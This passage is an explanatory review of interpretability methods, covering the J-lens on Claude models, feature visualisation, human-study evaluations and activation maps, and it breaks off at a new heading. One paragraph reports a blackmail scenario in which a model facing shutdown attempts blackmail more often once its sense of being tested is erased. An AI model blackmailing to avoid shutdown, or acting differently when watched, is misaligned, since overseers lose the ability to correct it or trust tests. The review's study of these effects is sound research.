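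They then built six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts. The J-lens ranked these concepts higher than the other lenses did on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. The tuned lens found almost nothing on two sets where the next token was uninformative, such as a full stop or a line break. However, the tuned lens was the best at predicting the next token at every depth, while the J-lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. A lens that predicts the output well can therefore be poor at revealing the intermediate concepts that lead to it.

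### Swapping a spider for an ant

A word in the list might still have no effect on the answer. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the amounts of two lens directions in the activation vector. Suppose the direction for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the direction for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation vector is

h = (2, 0, 1) = 2 × spider + 0 × ant + (0, 0, 1)

Exchanging the 2 and the 0 gives

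h′ = 0 × spider + 2 × ant + (0, 0, 1) = (1.2, 1.6, 1)

Everything outside the plane of the two directions stays the same. Because the two directions overlap, the original h has an inner product of 1.2 with the ant direction even though it has no ant component. The researchers therefore solved for the amount of each direction in h instead of exchanging the inner products.

With this swap at every position, Claude Sonnet 4.5's top answer to the question about legs changed from 8 to 6, the number of legs an ant has. This change is more informative than if the swap had made the model write "ant", which would be unsurprising because the method selects directions for their effect on output words.

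In a larger test of 50 two-step questions, replacing the intermediate concept with a random alternative from the same category produced the answer that matched the replacement in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. An alternative explanation is that the spider direction already contains some of the direction for "8". If so, swapping the intermediate concepts and swapping the answers should take effect at the same depth. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model was using the concept of a spider to calculate the answer.

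In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of a concept's representation the lens captures. They define the J-space as the set of vectors formed by adding a small number of lens directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. Without a limit on the number of directions, almost any vector would qualify, because the vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has coordinates. For each of 90 two-step questions, they used the difference of means, not the lens, to find a direction for the unstated concept. They then split this direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside the J-space typically explained only 10–15% of the direction's variance.

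| Swapped between the two concepts | Questions on which the answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| Lens directions | 60% |
| Part of the concept direction inside the J-space | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space part held fixed | 6% |

The small part inside the J-space produced most of the effect, and the last row suggests that the remainder worked largely by changing the J-space in later layers. This is strong evidence that the lens finds directions the model uses for such questions. But because the part inside the J-space is small, the lens leaves most of the activation vector undescribed.

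The same swap works better for some concepts than for others. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match. Across 16 such question types covering countries, months, animals and number words, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps failed more often when the original concept was already weak in the lens, especially for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space or represent them along directions that do not match their tokens.

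### What the list leaves out

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace, which in one neuroscientific theory holds the small part of the brain's information that is available for report and deliberate reasoning. If the comparison is right, a network will use much information that never appears in the lens.

In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 was given eight passages and four kinds of task that depended on the passage's language. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whichever task the model had. Swapping the representation of "Spanish" for that of "French" changed the model's answer when it had to name the language, and changed its example of a famous author in that language from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. A word can therefore appear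 in the lens, and even be important for other tasks, without affecting the task at hand.

Information can also affect the task without appearing in the list. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, yet almost no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared at twenty positions and the model answered 46. Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not move the line breaks. Someone looking only at the lens during the writing task might wrongly conclude that the model was not tracking line length.

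Gurnee and colleagues tested which abilities depend on lens directions more generally by erasing the ten most active directions at each position, across a band of layers. They did not erase directions for tokens that were already among the model's ten most likely outputs. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Performance on analogies, translation, summaries, sonnets and decoding a simple cipher fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification, judgments of grammar and finding answers in a given text were almost unaffected. Accuracy on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly.

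The boundary between these groups is not entirely clear. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that do not need the J-space. Yet the erasure sharply lowered scores on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with free-form answers. This may be because it removed words the model would have needed a few tokens later, which matters less when the answer is a letter.

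A similar problem affects a safety experiment in which Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, can blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. After the researchers erased the directions for these words, along with related directions, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The invited review objects that the erasure may change the model's behavior simply by stopping it from writing such words. A useful control would be to block the words in the output without changing the activations.

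### Where in the network the list makes sense

In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens gave meaningful lists from about 38% to 92% of the network's depth. In later layers, the lists mostly show the next token. In earlier layers they are mostly noise, but a reader may not notice because a ranked list always has a top word. One warning sign is low excess kurtosis, which means that no small group of tokens scores far above the rest. Excess kurtosis was near zero in the first third of the network. Displaying it beside the list would help readers avoid interpreting noise.

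The noise could come from the lens. In the early layers, its directions for the whole vocabulary occupy only a small share of the available dimensions, which makes words hard to tell apart. Or the early layers may contain little that corresponds to words the model could output.

One experiment partly separates these explanations, using a measurement that does not depend on the lens. The researchers replaced a country's name at the input with a mixture of the starting vectors of two countries, then measured where the resulting activation vector lay between the vectors each country produces alone. In the early layers, its position followed the proportions of the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the network, it stayed near one country's vector or the other's and switched abruptly between them as the proportions changed. The boundary therefore reflects a real change in the network,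 although the early layers may still contain concepts that the lens cannot find.

Even within the useful range, Gurnee and colleagues found some lists they could not interpret. They do not know whether these come from errors in the averaged Jacobian, concepts without a one-token name, or meaningful content they failed to recognise.

### Concepts that need several tokens

When Sonnet 4.5 processed the emails in the blackmail scenario, the J-lens showed "black" and "ext", apparently the beginnings of "blackmail" and "extortion". For a question with the unstated step "photosynthesis", the closest result was "phot". A reader has to guess the rest, and "black" could equally be a colour. A list also doesn't show how its words relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could describe a spider with eight legs or eight spiders.

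Models differ in which concepts have their own token. Qwen 3.6 27B has many Chinese tokens that stand for whole phrases. The reviewer, working with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, found that tokens meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence" appeared in the model's lens on ambiguous texts such as puns, crossword clues and lines of poetry. Steering against the directions for these tokens made the model less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme, but erasing the directions had little effect. The reviewer calls the results preliminary and suspects that English-centred models have similar representations that no single token can display.

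Gurnee and colleagues' template lens adds directions for longer words. For each of about 12,700 common words, a model writes short passages that end just before the word would appear. The researchers average the activation vectors at the last position, subtract the average for all words, and multiply by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which describes how the coordinates vary together. The result is a difference-of-means direction corrected for variation unrelated to the word. By Stein's lemma, it would approximate the J-lens direction if the activations followed a bell curve.

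The template lens displayed "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" in full. When the researchers swapped Tchaikovsky for Beethoven in a question about the composer of *Swan Lake*, the answer changed from "Russian" to "German". Swapping only the first tokens of the two names could not produce this change. On 126 two-step questions, the template lens's success stayed roughly constant for concepts of one to four tokens, while the J-lens did much worse on longer ones. But the template lens sometimes jumps ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does, and someone still has to choose its vocabulary in advance. Verbalisers, which describe an activation vector in prose, don't need a fixed word list but can produce false claims.

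### Replications on Qwen and GPT-2

The reviewer was convinced that language models store intermediate results in a form the J-lens can partly recover, but offered no strong opinion on the comparison with a global workspace. The reviewer expected the lens to miss some concepts and produce many false positives, and so to be more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

In the reviewer's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, tests with several languages and with misspelled words worked, but those with rhymes and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the set-up or because Qwen is weaker than Claude. On two-step questions, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. This fits the alternative explanation that Gurnee and colleagues had ruled out for Claude, in which the directions for "France" and "Paris" are related and the model needs no separate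 second step. The reviewer suspects that the questions were too easy. For now, the best evidence that the lens reveals reasoning steps comes from experiments on Claude.

An independent test on GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, had a more negative result. The tester used 60 new prompts to measure how highly each lens ranked the model's top choice for the next token. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in the 124-million-parameter version and at 22 of 23 in the 355-million-parameter version. In the early layers of the smaller version, the J-lens typically ranked that token in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it between 1 and 43. Using 150 texts instead of 30 to calculate the Jacobian made little difference.

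Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-lens worst at predicting the next token, so this result does not contradict theirs. They consider this a strength because they did not design the lens to predict the output. That explanation does not apply to the tester's other measure, which was how well each lens predicted the five tokens after the next one. The J-lens should have had an advantage there, but it was far behind on both versions of GPT-2.

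The test has its own weaknesses. Leaving the first 32 positions of each text out of the average improved the J-lens's typical rank in the early layers about twentyfold, though the J-lens still lost at every layer. The reviewer's replication on Qwen had skipped the first four positions because their activation vectors were unusually large. The test also used GPT-2, on which the logit lens works unusually well.

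The tester also did not check whether either lens could find an unstated intermediate concept, which is the main purpose of the J-lens. A fairer test would use two-step questions that a small model can answer, and compare how highly each lens ranks the unstated step and how often swapping that step changes the answer. If the logit lens also did better on this test, the J-lens's advantage would probably be limited to larger models.

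## Showing a feature through examples and synthesised images

A feature can be shown through inputs that activate it, leaving the reader to work out what they have in common. This is the usual alternative to a lens, which can only list words from the model's vocabulary and is little help when no single word describes the feature. An image classifier has no words beyond the names of its classes. The method works for a neuron, a probe's direction or a sparse autoencoder feature, because it only needs a number f(x) that measures how strongly the feature responds to an input x. For a direction, f(x) is the score of the activation vector.

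### Top examples and heatmaps

The simplest display is a set of top-activating examples. A researcher runs the network on a large dataset, sorts the inputs by the feature's activation f(x), and shows the first nine or so. For a language model, each example is usually a token with some of the text around it.

A photograph contains many things, so researchers often add a heatmap that shows where the feature activates. Many image classifiers are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same neuron at every place in the photograph. The copies of one neuron form a channel, and their activations form a grid that software can enlarge and lay over the photograph. For text, researchers can colour each token according to the feature's activation on it.

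A heatmap of activations shows where a feature is active, but the cause may be elsewhere in the input. In "Bring an umbrella, it is pouring", a rain direction might be strongly active at "it" because attention has carried information there from "umbrella". Highlighting "it" would be correct but would puzzle a reader. Other heatmaps estimate which parts of the input caused the activation. RISE makes many copies of a picture with random parts hidden, then averages the parts left visible, giving more weight to copies that kept the activation high. This can mislead because a half-hidden picture may be unlike anything the network normally processes.

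### Climbing towards the strongest response

Feature visualisation does without a dataset and looks for the input with the highest possible activation:

x* = argmax f(x)

No formula gives x* for a real network, so researchers approach it by gradient ascent. They start from random noise, calculate how f would change with each pixel, and move all the pixels a little in the direction that raises f. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes the step as

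x ← x + η ∂f/∂x

where η is the step size. Training a network uses the same kind of calculation to change the weights while the images stay fixed. Here the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

Suppose a picture has only two pixels, with brightness x₁ and x₂, and a neuron's activation is

f(x) = 4x₁ − x₁² − x₂²

The gradient is (4 − 2x₁, −2x₂). At the starting point (0.5, 0.5) it is (3, −1), so with η = 0.1 the first step leads to (0.8, 0.4). The second leads to (1.04, 0.32), and the process converges to (2, 0), where f reaches its maximum of 4. The neuron responds most to a bright pixel beside a black one. In a real network the process can also end at a local maximum, where f is higher than for similar pictures but may not be the highest overall.

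The image also depends on the choice of f, the quantity being maximised. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, in *Feature Visualization* (2017), mostly maximised the activation of a whole channel. They preferred the logit to the probability for showing what a classifier associates with a class. The easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to make the other classes less likely, which produces an image that is unlike those classes.

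### What the regularisers add

On a real image classifier, plain gradient ascent mostly produces noise and fine repeating patterns that activate the neuron strongly but rarely occur in photographs. *Feature Visualization* relates these images to adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that fool a network. To avoid such images, researchers restrict the search with regularisers, which favour more natural-looking pictures.

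One type penalises fine detail, for instance by subtracting a term for differences between neighbouring pixels. In the two-pixel example, maximising f(x) − (x₁ − x₂)² gives about (1.33, 0.67) instead of (2, 0). The black pixel has turned grey, although black would activate the neuron more, and the activation has dropped from 4 to 3.1. In a full-sized picture, the same penalty weakens real edges along with the noise.

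Another approach is to disturb the picture before every step, so that a pattern which only works at exact pixel positions gains little. *Feature Visualization* used 2,560 steps, and before each one it shifted the picture by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. It also searched over wave patterns and colour combinations instead of individual pixels, basing the colour combinations on statistics of the training photographs. This second change reduced fine noise as well, but the researchers could not tell whether it only sped up the search or also changed which local maximum the search reached.

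The strongest regularisers limit the search to pictures that a second network, a generator trained on photographs, can produce. The results are the most realistic, but *Feature Visualization* warns that it may be unclear which parts come from the network under study and which from the generator. If the generator's training pictures showed ears only on dogs, it may draw a whole dog for a neuron that detects ears. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes newer methods, DiffExplainer and DEXTER, that search for a prompt for an image generator. These avoid some hand-made rules, but the generator's biases can still affect the picture. Repeating the search with a different regulariser is a useful check, because anything that disappears probably did not come from the neuron.

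A single picture can also make a feature look narrower than it is. *Feature Visualization* describes a neuron whose synthesised image showed two eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. The researchers then generated several pictures at once, with an extra term that rewarded differences between them. Some had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron responds mainly to the texture of fur. The photographs that activated it supported this, and included a spoon similar to fur in texture and colour. But the extra term can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes.

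Choosing which picture to show can introduce bias. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied the method to a model that predicts brain activity. For a brain region that responds to faces, the picture with the highest predicted activation was not clearly the most face-like. The paper recommends running the search several times and choosing a picture by eye. This is reasonable when the region's preference is already known, but for an unknown feature it would favour whatever the researcher expects to see, so showing the pictures from every run is safer.

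Researchers now also use the method on sparse autoencoder features. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) studied a diffusion model, which generates a picture by removing noise over many time steps. One feature was especially active at three of these steps. At two of them, the synthesised images clearly showed a human figure whatever the random start, and dataset examples also showed human figures. At the third, the synthesised images were plain. Synthesising images for only one time step would therefore have given an incomplete account of the feature.

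### Predicting activations from pictures

The main argument for synthesised images is that they can separate what activates a neuron from what usually appears alongside it. Dog eyes and dog faces appear together in photographs, so the photographs that activate a neuron most strongly may not show which of the two it detects. If synthesised images do show this, they should help people predict how the neuron will respond to a new picture.

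Between 2020 and 2023, researchers in Tübingen tested this in a series of experiments, which are now partly historical because they used older classifiers and single neurons or channels. In the first, *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 and nine that activated it least. They then had to decide which of two new photographs activated the channel strongly. One photograph came from the top of the channel's range and the other from the bottom, which made the task as easy as possible.

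The ten participants were right 82% of the time with synthesised images and 92% with photographs. Without reference images, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment, 23 people were right 72% and 91% of the time, respectively. Experts did no better than lay people, and choosing channels that looked especially easy to interpret made no significant difference.

One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage when the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to understand how a network responds to natural inputs, which is a good reply if the aim is to predict responses to ordinary photographs. But people can recognise a photograph similar to the examples without knowing which part of it activates the channel, so the experiment does not show whether synthesised images are better for identifying causes.

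In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) started with a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a square patch hidden. In one copy the patch covered the area that affected the channel's activation most, and in the other it covered an area that affected it little. The 323 online participants had to choose the copy that still activated the channel more. The two first authors also did the task to provide an upper estimate of human performance.

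Participants shown synthesised images were right about 67% of the time. Those shown photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred outside the most important patch scored 66–67%. Participants who saw no reference images still scored 60%, and always choosing the copy with the main object visible would have scored 63%. The results therefore gave no sign that synthesised images show causes better than photographs do. The low scores are harder to interpret, because the two experts did only 1 to 6 percentage points better. The task may be hard even for someone who understands the channel, because a square of fixed size may not cover the relevant part of a picture well.

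The third study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), tested whether larger or more modern networks are easier to interpret. More than 1,900 people completed the original two-photograph task for 767 neurons and channels in nine models. The models had between 6.8 and 89 million parameters, and their training sets ranged from about 1 million to 400 million images. Accuracy with photographs was about 80% for all of them. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest, and photographs helped more than synthesised images for every model.

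The most important result came from a slightly harder version of the task, which the researchers ran on two of the models. They kept the same reference images but drew the test photographs from less extreme parts of the activation range, starting at the 99th percentile instead of the very top. Accuracy fell sharply when the reference images were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthesised. Activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top, so the new test photographs did not seem to belong to a different mode of behaviour. People had learned to recognise the images that produced the strongest activations, but had learned little about the rest.

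### Pointing and describing

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx et al., 2026) found a flaw in the two-photograph task. The study replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the range, which give almost no information about what a neuron detects. Accuracy should have fallen to chance, 50%, but it was 60.0% for the classifier ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. People could apparently rule out the wrong answer using the reference images that activated the neuron least. The 2023 study had reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, but subtracting the accuracy measured with mid-range images puts ViT-B/32 ahead.

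This weakens comparisons between models more than the comparison between photographs and synthesised images. Borowski and colleagues also tested a version with a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, which ruled out elimination. Photographs still did better, with 73% against about 65% for synthesised images.

To avoid the problem, Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between photographs with two other tasks. They studied sparse autoencoder features from six vision transformers and showed each feature through a synthesised image, nine top photographs and a heatmap for each photograph. Some participants saw a new photograph and clicked where they thought the feature would fire. Others described the feature in their own words. The analysis used responses from 377 people.

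The score for a click depends on the heatmap of the new photograph. If p is the share of the heatmap with lower values than the clicked point, and m is the same share for the heatmap's mean value, the score is

0.5 × p/m if p is below m

0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise

A click on a point with the mean value therefore scores 0.5, and a click on the highest point scores close to 1. For example, if the mean is higher than 70% of the heatmap's values and the clicked point is higher than 94% of them, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24/0.3 = 0.9. The table gives click scores multiplied by 100, the average similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, and people's confidence in their descriptions on a scale of 1 to 5.

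| Model | Trained on | Click score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

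ViT-B, trained on labelled images, did better on both tasks than the four general-purpose models of similar size. People were most confident about DINOv2, although it had the lowest click score and the least agreement. This is good evidence against judging a display by how clear it feels.

Models whose features fired in small, well-defined areas were easier to interpret. With only six models, this correlation is only suggestive, and the display included the heatmaps used to measure the area. Synthesised images always appeared with photographs and heatmaps, so the study does not show how much they contributed. Recent evaluations of new visualisation methods do not always test this either. In part of the user study for *VITAL* (2025), participants rated from 1 to 5 how well synthesised images matched a set of reference images. A high rating shows that a picture looks right, but someone could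 give it without being able to predict anything about the neuron.

### One neuron, several meanings

Top examples can mislead even if the network's activations are recorded perfectly. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT's final layer. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences were about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, they described events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase. Anyone who used only one of these datasets would have found a clear and simple meaning for the neuron.

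The researchers then examined 25 random neurons and 33 random directions, using four datasets with 624,712 sentences in total. Two people looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top examples or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the random selections. Neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across the datasets.

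Part of the explanation is geometric. Suppose weather reports have activation vectors near (0, 5) and scenes from novels have vectors near (0, −5), and a researcher ranks each group by the first coordinate. The top weather reports might lie near (3, 5), where the reports are about floods, and the top scenes near (3, −5), where people are crying. Each top group shares a theme because BERT places similar sentences close together. But the two top groups are far apart, so their themes need not be related. A simple linear classifier could in fact use BERT's vectors to tell the four datasets apart with high accuracy.

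The results also depended on who was looking for patterns. One person found an average of 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6. Some directions in BERT still appear to have a stable meaning. For 1.9% of pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily with the neuron's activation in all four datasets, which is far more than chance would produce.

The result for random directions is the most worrying, because a researcher can choose a direction without reference to what BERT has learned and still get convincing examples. A clear theme is therefore weak evidence that a direction is a meaningful unit. The finding also matters to the debate over neurons that respond to unrelated things, because a narrow dataset can make a neuron appear to respond to only one thing.

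### Pictures that take a different route

Feature visualisations have a further problem, because the network may process them differently from photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, first showed that this is possible by building a network in which it happens. They took a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts, and added a small classifier E whose output is 1 for photographs and 0 for synthesised images. They then combined these into a new unit A:

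B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

where k is a number larger than any activation of D or F. Suppose k = 10. For a photograph with D = 2 and F = 7, B is max(0, −8) = 0 and C is 7, so A is 7 and follows the feather unit. For a synthesised image with D = 9 and F = 1, B is 9 and C is max(0, −9) = 0, so A is 9 and follows the doughnut unit. Gradient ascent on A therefore produces a doughnut, although A responds to feathers in every ordinary photograph.

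The researchers added such circuits to the whole last layer of InceptionV1, which lowered its accuracy on photographs from 69.1% to 68.7%. A different method made all 512 units in a layer of ResNet-50 produce nearly the same picture without changing the accuracy. This method relies on synthesised images usually causing much larger activations than photographs. An added component can therefore stay inactive below a certain activation level and take over above it. A company could use such methods to hide something from an outside auditor, but these results do not show that ordinary networks behave this way.

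To test an ordinary network, Geirhos and colleagues compared how InceptionV1 processes photographs and synthesised images of the same class. They measured the correlation between the two sets of activations at each layer, rescaled so that 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The value was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, where photographs of cats were about as similar to synthesised cats as to photographs of aeroplanes or pizza. It rose only in the last third.

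Geirhos and colleagues may go too far in concluding that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images. Their measure includes every unit in a layer, and a photograph of a cat usually also contains a sofa or a garden, which a synthesised image may lack. Some of the difference they found between the two kinds of image could come from this scenery rather than from how the network recognises cats. A stricter test would compare only the units that contribute to the score for "cat". Even so, their result means that nobody can assume, without evidence, that a synthesised image activates a unit for the same reasons as a natural image.

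### Why a maximum reveals so little

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that better image synthesis cannot fully solve the problem. Suppose the search works perfectly and finds the input x_max with the highest activation, f_max, and the input x_min with the lowest, f_min. A person shown these inputs and their activations could guess that any new input has an activation halfway between the two extremes, and would never be wrong by more than (f_max − f_min)/2. The theorem states that no way of interpreting the display can guarantee a smaller error without further knowledge about f, the function that maps inputs to activations.

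The proof constructs two functions that have the same extremes but behave differently in between. If the input is a single number from 0 to 1, the functions can be

f₁(x) = max(0, 2x − 1)

f₂(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − 2x)

Both functions have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1, so they can produce the same display. The first stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises to 1, whereas the second rises to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. Anyone who uses the display to predict a value g at x = 0.5 will be wrong by |g| for the first function and |1 − g| for the second. These errors add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more.

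A small neural network can compute either function, so knowing that f is a neural network does not help. Knowing that f never decreases does not help either, because neither function decreases. The display does not even show whether the activation at x = 0.5 is closer to the highest or the lowest value. The display would be sufficient if f were known to be a straight line in one variable, because two points determine a line, but no real network is that simple.

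The theorem concerns the worst case, and Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often neurons in trained networks behave this badly. The theorem is also compatible with the 82% accuracy that Borowski and colleagues measured, because people can guess correctly for many real neurons without any guarantee that they will. The same argument applies to top-activating photographs, because two functions can share their ten highest points and differ everywhere else. But these photographs avoid the problem of unusual processing, because the network processes them like any other photograph.

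### What a careful display includes

The worst-case proof rules out a guarantee based on the extremes, but examples from the rest of the range can still show how a feature usually behaves. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature in a model that sorts news stories. The feature activated most strongly on text about nuclear weapons. Text with activations between 1.58 and 2.02 seemed to concern international conflict more broadly, and included a sentence about sending troops to Afghanistan and Iraq. A reader who saw only the top examples would have expected the feature to ignore that sentence.

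The examples should also suit the input a reader wants to understand. The umbrella sentence scored 2.5 on the rain direction, and the highest score in a large text collection might be 10. Nine examples that score above 9 could all describe downpours, while texts that score around 2.5 mention laundry and wet paint. To explain the umbrella sentence, a display should include examples with similar scores, chosen at random so that nobody can pick only the ones that fit. It should also state how many texts fall in each score range, because the strongest examples may be a tiny share of the cases where the feature fires.

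Near misses are inputs that closely resemble the top examples but do not activate the feature. They help to rule out explanations that fit the top examples equally well. If "The match was abandoned after the downpour" scores high, a researcher can try "The match was abandoned after the power cut". A low score would support the view that the feature concerns rain, while a high score would suggest that it concerns abandoned matches. Borowski and colleagues found that showing people weakly activating images as well as strongly activating ones tended to improve their predictions. But the weakly activating images were often very different from the top examples, which makes it easy to predict by elimination. A near miss differs in only one respect, so it shows more precisely where the feature's boundary lies.

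Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. The datasets need to differ in style and subject, since two collections of news stories may share the same gaps. It also helps to display the examples from each dataset separately, because the dataset with the highest activations could fill every place in a combined list.

A feature that passes all these checks may still have no effect on the network's output. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites Stevens and colleagues' advice to supplement top examples with controlled interventions on the features. Such interventions can also help show how much the weak activations matter. If setting all rain scores below 3 to zero leaves the model's predictions unchanged, the laundry and wet paint are probably unimportant, and a display that concentrates on downpours would fairly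 summarise what the feature does.

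## Mapping many representations at once

Sets of examples show one feature at a time. For an overview of a whole layer, researchers run the network on thousands of inputs, keep one activation vector for each, and plot each vector as a point in two dimensions. Inputs that the network represents similarly should lie close together. Because the layer may have thousands of dimensions, a layout algorithm first has to reduce each vector to two numbers. This reduction is part of extraction, and it introduces most of the errors in such maps.

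### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA), the older method for finding directions without labels, also produces maps. It plots each vector by its scores on the first two components. No other linear projection onto a plane keeps more of the variance. Because the projection can shrink distances but never increase them, two points are at least as far apart in the layer as they are on the map. Points that overlap on the map may still differ greatly along a third component.

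The share of variance captured by a map's two axes indicates how much the map leaves out. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) mapped 485,900 Wikipedia paragraphs, which a language model had converted into vectors of 768 numbers. The first two components captured 6.6% of the variance, and the map was a blur. For gene activity in mouse brain cells, they captured 49%, and the map clearly showed three major classes of cell. The review suggests printing these percentages on the axes, which is an easy way to keep readers from reading too much into a blurred map.

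### t-SNE and UMAP

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published t-SNE in 2008. It largely gives up on long distances and concentrates on keeping neighbours together. For each activation vector hᵢ, it first turns the distances to all the others into probabilities:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−‖hᵢ − h_k‖² / 2σᵢ²)

Close neighbours get high probabilities and distant points get almost none. The width σᵢ determines how far the neighbourhood of point i extends. The user doesn't set it directly but chooses a perplexity κ, and the algorithm adjusts each σᵢ until

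−Σⱼ p(j|i) ln p(j|i) = ln κ

Perplexity is a smoothed count of neighbours. If a point gave equal probability to 30 others and none to the rest, its perplexity would be 30. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, it would be about 2.8. σᵢ is smaller in crowded regions than in sparse ones, so every point has roughly the same number of neighbours.

For n points, the algorithm averages the two directions, pᵢⱼ = [p(j|i) + p(i|j)] / 2n, and defines a similar quantity for the positions yᵢ on the page:

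qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ_{k≠l} (1 + ‖y_k − y_l‖²)⁻¹

It then moves the points by gradient descent to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

L = Σ_{i≠j} pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

This loss penalises separating neighbours more than crowding unrelated points together. A pair of neighbours that the map separates, with p = 0.1 and q = 0.01, adds 0.23 to the loss, while a pair that the map draws too close together, with p = 0.01 and q = 0.1, adds −0.02. Crowding is still penalised overall, because all the q values must add up to 1, so a higher q for one pair leaves less for the others. The loss has many local minima, so different starting positions can lead to different maps.

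UMAP (2018) also works with neighbours. According to *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease*, it links each point to its nearest neighbours in a weighted graph, then looks for a layout whose graph has the lowest cross-entropy with the original. The number of neighbours plays the role that perplexity plays in t-SNE. De Bodt and colleagues explain that UMAP pulls neighbours together more strongly than t-SNE, which makes its clusters tighter. Both methods are better than PCA for finding clusters, but *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers widely use PCA for this.

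### Activation atlases

An activation atlas replaces the dots on a map with pictures that show what the network responds to in each region. Carter (2019) describes how to make one for an image classifier. Researchers run a million images through the network, keep the activation vector from one random position in each image, and lay the vectors out with UMAP. They then draw a grid over the layout, average the vectors in each cell, and fill the cell with a feature visualisation, an image synthesised to match that average.

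The atlas of InceptionV1 in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) has regions for electronics, buildings, food, animal ears, plants and watery backgrounds. The size of a cell reflects how many activations it averages. Its label is the class whose logit the average vector increases most, according to a linear approximation.

The average of a cell's activation vectors can fall where there are no activation vectors. If half the vectors in a cell are near (4, 0) and half are near (0, 4), the picture will depict (2, 2), which perhaps no photograph produces. Smooth transitions between neighbouring pictures may also come from the averaging. Showing a few real photographs from each cell beside its picture would reveal many of these mixtures.

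### Why a flat map must distort

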